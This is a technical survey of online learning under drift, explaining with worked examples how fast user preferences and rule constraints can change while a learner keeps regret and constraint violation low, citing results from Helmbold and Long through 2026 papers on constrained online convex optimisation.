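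The tolerable drift depends on how flexible the rules are. The standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of requests that the rules can label with every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, if every rule has the form "answer briefly if the question has fewer than c words", the rules can label any single question either way. But given two questions of different lengths, no choice of c labels the longer one "brief" and the shorter one "thorough", so d is 1. For *halfspaces*, which are rules that add up n weighted features and output yes if the total is above a cut-off, d is n + 1.

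If the labels are always correct, a learner can track drift of order ε²/d. The drift can be faster than ε³ because correct labels soon contradict a bad rule. A rule that is wrong on 10% of requests has only about a 0.5% chance of matching all the labels on 50 requests. In general, a window of m requests leaves an error of about d/m, which shrinks much faster than the 1/√m of ordinary averaging. Drift adds an error of about mΔ. The two errors balance at m = √(d/Δ), where the total is about √(dΔ). Setting this equal to ε gives Δ = ε²/d.

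Because the rule drifts, there may be no single rule that fits the whole window, so Helmbold and Long's learner uses whichever rule disagrees with the fewest recent examples. They prove that it tolerates drift of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)). Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the logarithm with a different algorithm. According to Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Long's result is the best general one known for a steady cap on drift, and the start-up period is only of order d/ε rounds. They also describe a more general model, inspired by Bartlett and co-authors, in which the learner must succeed on any stated set of rule sequences, and a cap on drift is only one way to define that set.

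Two users can send the same request and want different answers, so a single contradiction doesn't prove a rule wrong. To tell a rule that errs on 40% of requests from one that errs on 50%, the learner has to average over roughly a hundred requests. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, study this case in models that Bartlett introduced, where both the mix of requests and the answers users want can drift. The learner's error rate only has to come within ε of the best available rule's. They prove that a learner can meet this target when drift is of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that no learner can tolerate drift of more than order ε³/d.

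The derivation is almost the same as the one for the share of users. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the error from the last r examples as √(d/r) + rΔ. The best r is about (d/Δ²)^(1/3), which gives an error of about (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the tolerable drift is 0.001 per round with correct labels and 0.0001 with inconsistent ones.

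Inconsistent labels don't always have this effect. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider labels that flip at random, with a probability that may differ between requests but stays below some fixed level under one half. The best possible excess error is then again about √(dΔ), so the learner can track drift of order ε²/d, up to logarithms. Each type of request still has a clear majority answer, so a wrong rule disagrees with most of the labels on the requests it gets wrong. The tolerable drift shrinks as that majority gets smaller. If up to 45% of labels are flipped, it is about a tenth of what it would be with correct labels.

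But a learner that achieves this may take impractically long to run. For halfspaces where every request lies clearly on one side of the cut-off, Ma and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose extra error grows with Δ^(1/3), so the tolerable speed again scales with the cube of the allowed extra error. The algorithm retrains on blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) examples, the same scaling as the best window for the share of users. They also show that no fast algorithm can improve on the cube root, assuming a conjecture about the power of tests based on low-degree polynomials. So a developer with enough data to follow a fast-moving goal could still lack the computing power to follow any but a much slower one.

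### Water trucks

To prove that drift much above ε²/d is too fast even with correct labels, Helmbold and Long imagine a water truck driving along a dusty road. The truck is either empty or spraying, with equal probability. Every minute somebody picks a random point on the road, and the learner has to say whether it is wet before looking. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first time the chosen point is behind the truck, the learner can only guess, but after seeing that point it knows whether the truck is spraying.

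The proof uses n trucks on n roads of equal length, each independently full or empty. For the assistant, the roads could be n topics, in each of which a taste for brief answers may or may not be spreading from one request to the next. Together the trucks pass a share Δ of all points per round, which is the most the rule may change. Suppose they drive for √(n/Δ) rounds:

- They have now passed a share √(nΔ) of all points, so this is the chance that the next point lies behind a truck.
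- The chance that no earlier point has given that truck away is about 61%.
- If none has, the learner guesses wrong half the time.

The learner's probability of a mistake is therefore at least about 0.3√(nΔ), which exceeds ε once Δ is above roughly 11ε²/n. Helmbold and Long use looser rounding to keep the proof simple, and prove that no learner can track these rules with accuracy ε if the drift is at least e⁴ε²/n, or about 55ε²/n. Their theorem holds for ε up to 1/e², or about 0.135. The same bound applies to halfspaces with n features, because halfspaces can reproduce the truck example.

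With ten roads and ε = 0.1, the theorem shows that the required accuracy is out of reach at a drift of 0.055 per round. This is unsurprising, because at that speed the rule could change on every possible request within 19 rounds. Calculating the probabilities exactly for this case lowers the threshold to about 0.011.

Helmbold and Long guarantee success only at a far lower speed. The trucks' rules have a VC dimension d equal to n, here 10, and the theorem requires a window of (192d/ε) ln(192/ε) examples, or about 145,000. The rule may then drift by at most ε/12 over the whole window, or about 0.00000006 per round. At that speed, a rule would need at least 17 million rounds to change on every request.

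| Drift per round, for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 | Status |
|---|---|
| 0.055 | Impossible by the published theorem |
| 0.011 | Impossible by the same argument without rounding |
| 0.001 | ε²/d with a constant of 1 |
| 0.00000006 | Guaranteed by Helmbold and Long |

The highest and lowest speeds differ by a factor of almost a million. The logarithm accounts for a factor of less than eight, and the rest comes from constants, which Helmbold and Long list among their open problems. The theory is therefore of very little use to a developer who needs a specific number.

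The guarantee is less restrictive for a busy service, because its limit on drift applies per labelled request, not per day. If the assistant received 145,000 correctly labelled requests a day, the guarantee would still hold with the rule changing on about 0.8% of requests each day.

### Accurate on average or in every round

Over 10,000 rounds, an average excess loss of 0.1 could mean an excess loss of 0.1 in every round, or none in 9,000 rounds and 1 in each of the other 1,000. Regret bounds don't distinguish between these cases, so a developer who has to keep the assistant's errors within a safety margin needs a guarantee for every round, as in the theory of drifting concepts.

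To guarantee accuracy in every round, the developer must assume more about the drift. A variation budget allows sudden jumps, and no learner can be reliably accurate in the first round after an unannounced jump. Helmbold and Long avoid this problem by capping the drift between every two consecutive rounds.

Hanneke and colleagues allow the drift to vary and bound the error in each round separately. If the rule changes completely and then stays fixed for m rounds, their bound is of order (d/m) log(m/d). With d = 10, this falls below 0.1 after about 360 rounds, leaving out constants. A jump like this would barely change the average error over a long horizon, but for those 360 rounds the developer has no assurance that the assistant meets the standard.

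The lower bounds differ in the same way. The block argument of Besbes and colleagues shows that losses add up over the whole horizon. The water-truck argument shows that the learner does badly in one round, which the adversary can choose in advance. As it stands, it doesn't show that the learner's average is poor.

Helmbold and Long's guarantee covers every round, but it limits a probability of a mistake that is averaged over all the examples the learner might have seen. An unlucky run of examples can still leave the learner with a much worse rule. More recent papers therefore give bounds on the error that hold with a stated probability. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) gives such a bound on how far a learner that follows noisy gradients is from the moving optimum at a given time.

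The main guarantee of Ma and colleagues holds with a probability of at least 90% in any given round, so it can still fail in 1,000 rounds out of 10,000. Limiting the chance of failure in each round to 0.00001 is enough to be 90% sure that none of the 10,000 rounds fails. In the bound of Hanneke and colleagues, with d = 10 and a window of 360 examples, this stricter requirement raises the part of the error due to limited data by only about a quarter.

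## When is it impossible to perform well and also keep the rules?

A learner that only has to please users can keep its average regret low if their tastes drift slowly enough. If it must also follow rules, even a single change over the whole horizon can force it either to give up a large share of the available reward or to break the rules by a large amount in total.

Suppose the developer can ship a risky version of the assistant or a safe one, and the rule only has to hold on average over the horizon. In the first half, the risky version pleases users but exceeds the limit. In the second half, either of two things may happen:

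| Version | First half | Second half, case A | Second half, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Earns 1, adds 1 unit of violation | Earns 0, gives back 1 unit | Earns 0, adds 0 |
| Safe | Earns 0, adds 0 | Earns 0, adds 0 | Earns 0, adds 0 |

In case A, always shipping the risky version earns T/2 over T rounds, and later slack exactly cancels its violations. That makes it the comparator, which is the best fixed action that satisfies the rule on average. Case B has no later slack, so the comparator is the safe version, which earns nothing.

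The two cases look identical during the first half. If the learner ships the risky version in a fraction p of those rounds, it earns pT/2. Its regret in case A is (1−p)T/2 and its violation in case B is pT/2, which add up to T/2 for any p. Over 100 months, a developer who ships the risky version in half of the first 50 months faces either a regret of 25 or a violation of 25, and any other fraction makes one of the two larger.

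The reward changes only once, by 1 point, and the constraint once, by at most 2 units. Without rules, a variation budget of 1 over 10,000 rounds would give a regret of order 460, and the average regret per round would shrink as the horizon grew. Here the worse of the two totals is at least 2,500, and its average is at least ¼ per round however long the horizon is.

Making the change gradual doesn't help much either. If the risky version's reward and constraint value shift steadily over the middle third of a 10,000-round horizon, the constraint moves by at most about 0.0006 per round. But the learner still has to act through the first third before the cases diverge, so its regret in case A and its violation in case B add up to at least T/3.

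### The original theorem

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that if the rules can change arbitrarily, no learner can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against a comparator that only has to satisfy the rules on average.

The proof uses a game in which nature makes each round strict or lenient. In the assistant's case, the risky version always earns 1 point, but it is one unit over the limit in strict rounds and one unit under it in lenient ones. The safe version is always one unit under the limit, but it earns 0 points in lenient rounds and loses 1 in strict ones.

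Nature keeps the rounds strict for as long as the learner has shipped the risky version more than ¾ of the time. Once that share falls to ¾, nature makes the rounds lenient for as long as the strict spell lasted, and then starts again. There are two possibilities:

- If the share never falls to ¾, the rounds stay strict for ever and the violation approaches at least ½ unit per round.
- If it keeps falling to ¾, then at the end of each lenient spell exactly half of all rounds have been strict. Always shipping the risky version would have earned 1 per round and met the limit on average. The learner has shipped it in at most ⅞ of the rounds, so it is at least ⅛ of a point per round behind.

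The safe version in this game has a full unit of room in every round, so even a large safety margin doesn't remove the impossibility.

*Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith, 2022) shows that the impossibility remains even if the learner sees each round's loss and constraint before acting, because it still lacks information about later rounds. If the company had announced in January that it would relax the limit in July, the developer would know that case A applied and could match the comparator.

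Mannor and colleagues also showed that if a share q of the rounds in their game is strict, the learner can still guarantee an average reward of 1−q. When half the rounds are strict, this is ½, compared with 1 for the comparator. A learner that met the limit separately in the strict and lenient rounds would earn the same, because it would have to alternate between the versions in the strict rounds, earning 0 on average, and would earn 1 in the lenient rounds. For a single constraint, Mannor and colleagues prove that no higher target of this kind is attainable.

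The impossibility disappears in two special cases. In the first, the constraint value depends only on the learner's action, so the rules are fixed. In the second, it depends only on nature, so the learner's choices don't affect whether it keeps the rules. Against a fixed comparator, then, drifting tastes alone don't create the conflict. It arises only if the rules change and affect some versions more than others.

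### When to spend a budget

Drifting tastes alone can cause the same problem if the comparator can change over time. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Liu, Jiang and Li, 2022) studies learners with a limited stock of some resource. Each action uses up some of the stock, and the learner has to stop when it runs out.

For example, suppose that the developer can pay expert reviewers for only half of the T rounds. A reviewed round earns 1 in the first half of the horizon, and an unreviewed round earns nothing. In the second half, a reviewed round earns either 1+Δ or 1−Δ. The developer doesn't know which until then:

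- If the developer has used at least T/4 reviews by half time, the value rises to 1+Δ. The best plan would have been to save every review for the second half, so the developer loses Δ on each review already used.
- If the developer has used fewer, the value falls to 1−Δ. The best plan would have been to use them all in the first half, so the developer loses Δ on each review saved.

Either way, the regret is at least TΔ/4, which is 250 points when T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1. This bound grows in proportion to T even though the variation budget is only 0.1. Spreading the reviews evenly over the horizon has a regret of exactly TΔ/4 in both cases, so no other strategy can do better in the worst case.

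The rule in this example never changes, since a review always uses one unit and the total stock is fixed. The example is still consistent with the exception that Mannor and colleagues found for fixed rules, because their comparator has to act the same way throughout, while the comparator of Liu and colleagues can vary when it uses units.

Since the usual variation budget V doesn't capture this loss, Liu and colleagues add a global measure, W. It sums the distance of each round's expected rewards from their average over the whole horizon:

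W = Σ ‖μ_t − μ̄‖

Here μ_t lists the expected rewards of all actions in round t, μ̄ is the average of these lists, and the distance between them is the largest difference for any action. A second sum does the same for the amount of resources each action consumes. V adds up the changes from one round to the next, while W also depends on how long a change lasts. The table shows V and W when one action's reward changes by 0.1 during 10,000 rounds.

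| Pattern | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.1 for 100 rounds, then returns | 0.2 | 20 |
| Rises steadily by 0.1 over the horizon | 0.1 | 250 |
| Rises by 0.1 at half time and stays there | 0.1 | 500 |
| Alternates every round | 1,000 | 500 |

W is small for a brief disturbance and large for a slow change that never reverses. Liu and colleagues prove that worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to W, in addition to the losses from V. Their algorithm plans each round as if the budget were split evenly across rounds, and its regret matches these lower bounds apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of resources. The algorithm needs to know V in advance but not W.

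W doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so one permanent change and a regular alternation get the same score. It therefore describes the worst order in which the same changes could arrive. A developer with a reliable forecast, such as one who knew that tastes alternated, could plan for the changes and do better.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for drifting rules. The measure, C, is the total distance between the rules in force and the single fixed rule closest to them all. If the paper's learner has full information and some action is always strictly safe, its regret and hard violation each stay within about √T + C. In the two-case example, C is proportional to T, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, as it must be given the impossibility result.

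### The price of insisting on the rules

A developer could decide that the total violation must stay sublinear whatever happens, and ask how much reward is still available. The answer depends on the safety margin ρ. With constraint values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, ρ is the room that some safe action leaves in every round. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, show that a learner can guarantee a share of ρ/(1+ρ) of the best reward, minus a sublinear amount, and that no learner can guarantee a larger share. (The inequality in their printed theorem points the other way, but their text and proof agree on this version.)

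The share of the best possible reward that the developer can count on is 50% for ρ = 1, 33% for ρ = 0.5 and 9% for ρ = 0.1. Suppose again that the limit is five bad medical answers per thousand and that the assistant's safest version gives two, which leaves a margin of three. If the worst version could exceed the limit by 30 per thousand in a bad month, ρ is 3/30, or 0.1, and the developer could count on only about an eleventh of that reward.

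The formula comes from a simple mixture. With ρ = 0.1, the learner could ship the highest-earning version in one round out of every 11 and the safe version in the other ten. The highest-earning version adds at most 1 unit of violation, and each round of the safe version offsets at least 0.1, so on average the mixture keeps the rule however the rule changes. It also earns at least 1/11 of the best reward. As Stradi and colleagues point out, choosing between the two versions at random in these proportions satisfies the rule in every round in expectation, so a sensible learner never has to exclude this mixture.

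To prove that no learner can guarantee more, Bernasconi and colleagues use another pair of cases. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the risky version earns 1 and adds 1 unit per round in the first half, while the safe version earns nothing and gives back 0.1. The second half again has two possibilities:

- In case A, the risky version earns nothing and gives back 1 unit per round. Shipping it throughout earns 5,000 points and meets the rule on average.
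- In case B, the risky version keeps earning 1 and adding 1, and the safe version's margin shrinks almost to zero.

In case B the learner can offset almost none of its violation in the second half, so it has to bring the violation near zero by the halfway point. If it ships the risky version N times in the first half, shipping the safe version the rest of the time offsets 0.1 × (5,000 − N). The violation stays near zero only if N is at most about 455. Because the learner cannot tell the cases apart in time, it earns at most about 455 in case A, which is 9% of 5,000.

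This figure is low partly because the margin vanishes in case B. If the developer knew that the safe version would keep its margin of 0.1 throughout, the learner could offset another 500 units in the second half. It could then ship the risky version about 909 times in the first half, and this pair of cases would rule out only shares above 18%. So a reliable promise that a fallback will stay safe is useful even before anyone uses the fallback.

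Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, had already given guarantees against the best fixed strategy that satisfies the rules over the whole horizon. Bernasconi and colleagues use a more demanding standard, comparing their learner with the best action chosen without regard to the rules. Their lower bound holds under either standard, because the best action in case A also satisfies the rule on average.

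The 9% figure is the worst case when rewards and constraints can change arbitrarily. If they come from fixed distributions, the algorithm of Bernasconi and colleagues collects nearly as much reward as the best strategy that satisfies the rules in expectation, with regret and violation both of order √T. It doesn't require advance information about which case applies. However, the bound is on soft violation, so safe rounds can still offset harmful ones.

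### A comparator that borrows

All these impossibility results depend on a comparator that can exceed the limit in some rounds and offset the excess in later ones. In the two-case example, the comparator in case A exceeds the limit in every round of the first half, and the second half has enough slack to offset this.

This standard is fair when only the total matters, as with an annual budget of reviewers' hours. Mannor and colleagues tested their methods on a computer processor that saves power by sleeping, with a limit on the user's average delay. A few slow moments do little harm if the machine is usually quick. In such cases the regret is a real loss, because a plan that kept the rules would have done better.

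A comparator that borrows against later slack is a poor standard for medical advice, where later care doesn't undo earlier harm. The slack may also never arrive. A developer who copied the comparator's early behaviour would be gambling that it does (case A), and if it doesn't (case B), nothing would offset the harm. For rules of this kind, high regret against a borrowing comparator may only mean that the developer refused to harm people for a better score.

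The conflict in the two-case example disappears if the comparator has to obey the rule in every round. The comparator must then ship the safe version throughout the first half and earns nothing, so a learner that does the same has no regret and no violation. According to *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025), the impossibility result led later researchers to adopt this weaker comparator, which allows good guarantees under suitable assumptions.

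With the changed comparator, the cautious learner in case A still earns T/2 less than it could have, but that amount no longer counts as regret. A developer comparing two published guarantees should therefore check which comparator each one uses, because a learner can have sublinear regret and still give up everything a borrowing plan would have gained.

Intermediate standards let the comparator overspend briefly if it makes up the difference soon after. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the comparator to meet its budget over shorter windows instead of only over the whole horizon. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) finds that when the comparator can shift its spending only within windows of w rounds, the best possible regret is of order √(wT).

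The lower bound comes from a random walk. Suppose the value of spending randomly rises or falls by ε from one half-window to the next. The learner gains nothing on average by waiting, because the expected later value equals the current one. The comparator has hindsight, so it spends in the better half of each window and gains about ε per round, or εT in total. But values must stay between 0 and 1, and a random walk with steps of ε reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps. For the walk to last through all T/w windows, ε can be at most about √(w/T), which gives a regret of √(wT). With 10,000 rounds, the regret is of order 100 if the comparator must balance its budget every round, 1,000 if it has 100 rounds to do so, and 10,000 if it has the whole horizon.

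If a rule already covers a set period, such as a quarterly limit on reviewers' overtime, a developer could set the window length w to that period. For medical harm, even a window of two rounds lets a good answer to one patient offset a bad answer to another.

Besides borrowing, measurement error can also make it impossible to perform well and keep the rules. In *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026), the comparator must satisfy every round's actual constraint, but the learner sees constraint values only with random errors. If the distribution of these errors can vary, regret and hard violation cannot both be sublinear, even when the constraints themselves come from a fixed distribution. If the errors are normally distributed and their distribution is fixed, regret and hard violation cannot both stay below a power of T with an exponent less than 1. A developer who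 estimates the rate of bad medical answers by auditing a sample faces this kind of error even if the limit never changes.

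## What can be guaranteed when the rules change slowly or some action stays safe?

A learner can keep both its regret and its hard violation low if some action satisfies every rule from start to finish, or if the rules change little in total. This assumes that the comparator must obey the rule in every round, and that the learner gets full and accurate information about each round's rule after acting.

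Researchers call this problem *constrained online convex optimisation*. Its losses and constraints are convex, so if a rule allows two actions, it also allows every mixture of them.

### An action that is always allowed

Suppose one action, x*, satisfies every rule over the whole horizon, but the learner doesn't know which action it is. This assumption is weaker than requiring a safety margin, because x* can satisfy the rules with no room to spare. The version of the assistant that refuses nearly all medical questions might be such an action.

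A simple algorithm exploits this. After each round it does two things:

- It takes a gradient step to reduce that round's loss.
- It *projects* the result, which means moving it to the nearest action that satisfies all the rules revealed so far.

The set of actions that satisfy all the rules so far can only shrink, and it never becomes empty because it always contains x*. Projecting onto a convex set never takes the learner further from any point in that set, so the projections don't undo its progress towards x*. The usual analysis of gradient descent therefore still gives a regret of order √T against the best action that every rule allows.

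The learner breaks a rule only when a new rule excludes its current action. If the constraints have slopes of at most 1, the violation is at most the distance from that action to the new allowed set. When actions lie on a single scale, from 0 for the briefest version to 1 for the most thorough, these distances add up to at most 1 over any number of rounds. This is because the allowed set is an interval that starts with length 1, and a rule that leaves the learner a distance p outside must cut at least p off one end. For example, if the upper limit falls from 1 to 0.8 and later to 0.5, a learner that is always at the limit exceeds the new limit by 0.2 and then 0.3.

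Vaze and Sinha (2025) introduced this algorithm in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation*. A year earlier, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze had achieved √T regret with a hard violation of order √T log T. That earlier method adds each round's constraint to its loss, with a weight that depends on the violation so far, and runs gradient descent on the sum. Because it ignores the shape of the allowed set, its violation can be larger than necessary. Vaze and Sinha construct a one-dimensional problem where the earlier method's violation is of order √T log T, or about 920 for T = 10,000, while the projecting method's stays below a constant.

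The violation also stays below a constant in higher dimensions if the allowed sets have simple shapes, such as balls, or boxes that limit each feature separately. Rules that restrict combinations of features are harder to handle.

### Cutting corners

Suppose the assistant varies in both thoroughness and caution, and the rules limit combinations of the two. The allowed set is now a region of the plane. A new rule can cut a thin corner off this region and leave the learner outside, and later rules can do the same from many other directions, so the region's width no longer limits the total.

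In *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) solve this by tracking both the area and the perimeter of the region. Suppose a rule leaves the learner a distance p outside the new region, and the cut has length w inside the old one. The cut removes at least a triangle with height p and base w, so the area falls by at least pw/2. The perimeter also falls, because the triangle's base replaces its other two sides. When w is larger than p, the perimeter falls by roughly p²/w.

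A wider cut therefore removes more area but less perimeter. The product of the two decreases is about p³/2 for any w. If there are T equal cuts, each can remove at most 1/T of the original area and perimeter. Then p³ is of order 1/T², p is of order T^(−2/3), and the T violations add up to order T^(1/3). Unequal cuts don't give a total of higher order.

When the slopes and the diameter of the region are at most 1, the explicit bound is 4T^(1/3), or about 86 over 10,000 rounds. Before this result appeared in March 2026, researchers widely believed that no learner with √T regret could keep its worst-case violation below order √T in two or more dimensions. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, from October 2025, described violation of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, as optimal.

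### How low could the violation go?

Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the algorithm's violation in two dimensions is in fact constant. Their next paper, *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, July 2026), disproved this by showing that in d dimensions the algorithm's worst-case violation is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)). This is T^(1/4) in two dimensions and T^(1/3) in three, and the exponent approaches ½ as d grows.

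In two dimensions with T = 10,000, and leaving out constants, the construction starts with a disc containing 100 rings, each with 10 marked points. The learner begins at a point on the outer ring. A new rule cuts off a small cap around this point, which leaves the learner about 0.01 outside the allowed region. Over the next 10 rounds, the losses lead the learner to the next point, where another rule cuts off a cap. Each cap is too small to include any other marked point, so every point is still allowed when the learner arrives. After the last point on a ring, the process continues on the next ring inwards. The 1,000 cuts of 0.01 add up to a violation of 10, which is T^(1/4).

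The losses in this construction match the algorithm's own step sizes, so the result doesn't apply to other learners. The best bound known for all learners is much weaker. Balasundaram and colleagues derive it by using half the dimensions for the standard problem that forces √T regret and the other half for an earlier problem that forces violation of order √d, which doesn't grow with T.

The table gives the orders for T = 10,000, without constants. The upper bound for three or more dimensions comes from a 2026 result by Sarkar and Sinha, which Balasundaram and colleagues report.

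| Dimensions | Least violation for any learner | Least worst case for step-then-project | Guarantee for step-then-project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 10 | 22 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 22 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 63 | 100 |

With 10 dimensions, then, the known bounds do not settle whether some other learner with √T regret could keep its total violation to a few units or whether every such learner must incur far more.

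A developer who cares more about the rules can accept more regret in exchange for less violation. Sinha and Vaze, in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give algorithms with regret of order T^β and violation of order T^(1−β), ignoring logarithmic factors, for any β of at least ½. With β = ¾ and T = 10,000, the regret is of order 1,000 and the violation of order 10. The algorithms are practical if the developer chooses among a modest number of versions, or if the losses and constraints are smooth, meaning their slopes change gradually. The general algorithm needs about T^d computation steps per round, which is impractical even for small d.

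### Obeying the last revealed rule

Sometimes no action satisfies every rule, so projecting onto all past rules eventually fails. For example, one year's policy might forbid the assistant to answer a type of medical question, and the next year's might count a refusal as a breach.

The learner can obey just the last rule it has seen. In round t, it picks any action with g_{t−1}(x_t) ≤ 0. The new constraint can exceed the old one at x_t by no more than the largest change at any action, so

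g_t(x_t) ≤ max over x of |g_t(x) − g_{t−1}(x)|.

Let V_g be the sum of these largest changes, which measures change in the constraints as V does for the losses. The hard violation is then at most V_g plus the violation in the first round, before the learner has seen any rule. If the limit on bad medical answers falls from five per thousand to four and later to three, the excesses after the first month add up to at most 2 per thousand, whether the learner runs for 100 months or 10,000.

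This argument works without convexity or a safety margin, and the learner may choose any action that the last rule allows. However, it requires accurate information. If the developer's audit of a version is off by up to e, an action that seems allowed may already exceed the old limit by e. The bound then rises by e in every round, or by eT over a horizon of T rounds.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, give an upper limit on violation of order √(KT) when the rule changes only K times in T rounds. They assume that the learner sees each whole constraint after acting and that constraint values never exceed B. Under the same assumptions, a learner that obeys the last revealed rule breaks the current one in at most K + 1 rounds, so its violation is at most (K + 1)B. With T = 10,000, K = 4 and B = 1, that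 is 5, while √(KT) is 200.

The learner can do this and still have low regret. The paper measures regret against a fixed action that satisfies every rule, so gradient descent projected onto the last revealed rule has √T regret, for the same reason as before.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm checks for slow drift, regular cycles and sudden switches in the constraints, and adjusts to whichever it finds. On real data, including electricity scheduling, it reduced total constraint violation by up to 53% compared with methods that ignore such patterns.

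A learner that obeys only the last rule does badly when the rules cycle. Suppose the limit on length alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and users always prefer longer answers. A learner that always moves to the previous round's limit exceeds the current one by 0.2 every second round, which adds up to 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that remembers every rule stays at 0.4 after the first two rounds and never breaks the rule again, but it gives up 0.2 every second round relative to a comparator that follows the current limit.

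### A limit that flips at random

A learner that knew the limits alternated could follow them perfectly, but no learner can do this if they are unpredictable. Suppose a coin toss in each round sets the limit on x to either b − h or b + h, and each extra unit of x reduces the loss by one unit. The comparator always sits exactly at the limit, which is b on average. The learner has to choose x before the toss. For any x between the two limits:

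- expected regret = b − x
- expected violation = ½(x − b + h)

The regret plus twice the violation is exactly h, whichever x the learner picks. If x is below b − h or above b + h, the sum is larger. Over T rounds, therefore,

expected regret + 2 × expected hard violation ≥ hT.

The limit moves by 2h in about half of the rounds, so V_g is also about hT. With h = 0.01 and T = 10,000, both are about 100. Three simple strategies all reach the minimum:

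| Choice of x | Expected regret | Expected hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the lower limit | 100 | 0 |
| The last revealed limit | 0 | 50 |
| Always the upper limit | −100 | 100 |

The regret in the last row is negative because the learner beats the comparator by breaking the rule.

The same holds for slower changes. If the coin is flipped only once every H rounds, the learner knows the limit after the first round of each block. Only that first round has a cost, so the minimum cost and V_g both fall by a factor of H. At any speed of change, a learner with no regret must therefore violate the limit by about half of V_g, and obeying the last revealed rule is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

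In this example, b − h is always allowed. A learner that stays there never violates a constraint and has no regret against the best fixed action, so the example is consistent with the results for step-then-project. The learner has regret only against a comparator that moves. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) shows how a learner can avoid every violation when constraints change slowly, but with extra regret.

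### Penalties that rise after violations

Many algorithms put a price on violations instead of enforcing past rules directly. They are known as *primal-dual* methods because they update two things, the action (primal) and a penalty weight λ (dual). In each round, the learner adjusts its action to reduce f_t(x) + λ_t g_t(x). It then updates the weight:

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + μ g_t(x_t))

Here μ is a small step size. Going over the limit raises the weight, and being under the limit lowers it. Suppose the assistant is 2 under the limit, 3 over, 2 under and 1 over in four successive months. If μ is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0, the weight becomes 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2.

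Each round adds at least μ g_t(x_t) to the weight, so the soft violation over the whole horizon is at most the final weight divided by μ. Keeping the weight from growing too large is therefore enough to control the violation.

A safety margin limits the growth of the penalty weight λ. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and some action always has g_t(x) ≤ −ρ. That action's penalised loss is at most 1 − λρ, which is below 0 once λ exceeds 1/ρ, while every action that breaks the rule has a penalised loss above 0. The learner therefore moves towards actions with slack, and the weight falls again. For ρ = 0.1, the threshold is a weight of 10. With μ = 1/√T and T = 10,000, a final weight of 10 would mean a soft violation of at most 1,000. Actual guarantees are looser, because the learner needs time to find the better action and the weight can keep rising meanwhile.

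This simple update controls only soft violation, because months under the limit lower the weight, which reduces the penalty for later violations. An algorithm can limit hard violation by adding only the excesses to the weight.

### When tastes and rules both drift

Wang, Yan and Liu (2024) use a weight of this kind in *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning*. It rises with each excess, fades slightly every round and never falls below a fixed floor. The floor is proportional to T in the paper's settings, so the penalty is very heavy from the start and the learner comes close to obeying the last revealed rule. The hard violation is therefore of order V_g, and the regret is of order √(PT), where P is the path length of the best allowed action in each round. The algorithm needs no safety margin. In a simulation with randomly changing constraints, its hard violation was over 40%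 lower than an earlier algorithm's, and its loss was no higher.

In the paper, V_x and V_g are exponents of T, not budgets. For example, a path length P of 10 over T = 10,000 rounds equals T^(1/4), so V_x is ¼. The paper's regret rate, T^((1+V_x)/2), is then about 316, the same as √(PT).

The total change in the constraints can be a misleading measure because it grows in proportion to T even if just two rules alternate, as Supantha and Sinha (2025) point out in *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization*. Their bound on violation depends instead on how far the best allowed action moves. If both rules allow the same best action, that distance is zero and the violation is of order √T.

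Supantha and Sinha get this result by adding two penalties to each round's loss: the violation itself, and the distance to the allowed set multiplied by twice the steepest possible slope of the losses. Leaving the allowed set then never lowers the combined loss, however much the original loss would fall. This prevents the learner from gaining negative regret by breaking rules, as it did at the upper limit in the coin-toss example, so the regret on the combined losses also limits the violation. They minimise the combined losses with the method of Zhang, Lu and Zhou, which runs several copies of gradient descent. Regret and hard violation are then both of order √((1+P)T).

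Which bound is smaller depends on how much the tastes and the constraints each change. For T = 10,000, if tastes change enough that P is 1,000 but the constraints change by only 1 in total, then V_g is 1 and √((1+P)T) is about 3,200.

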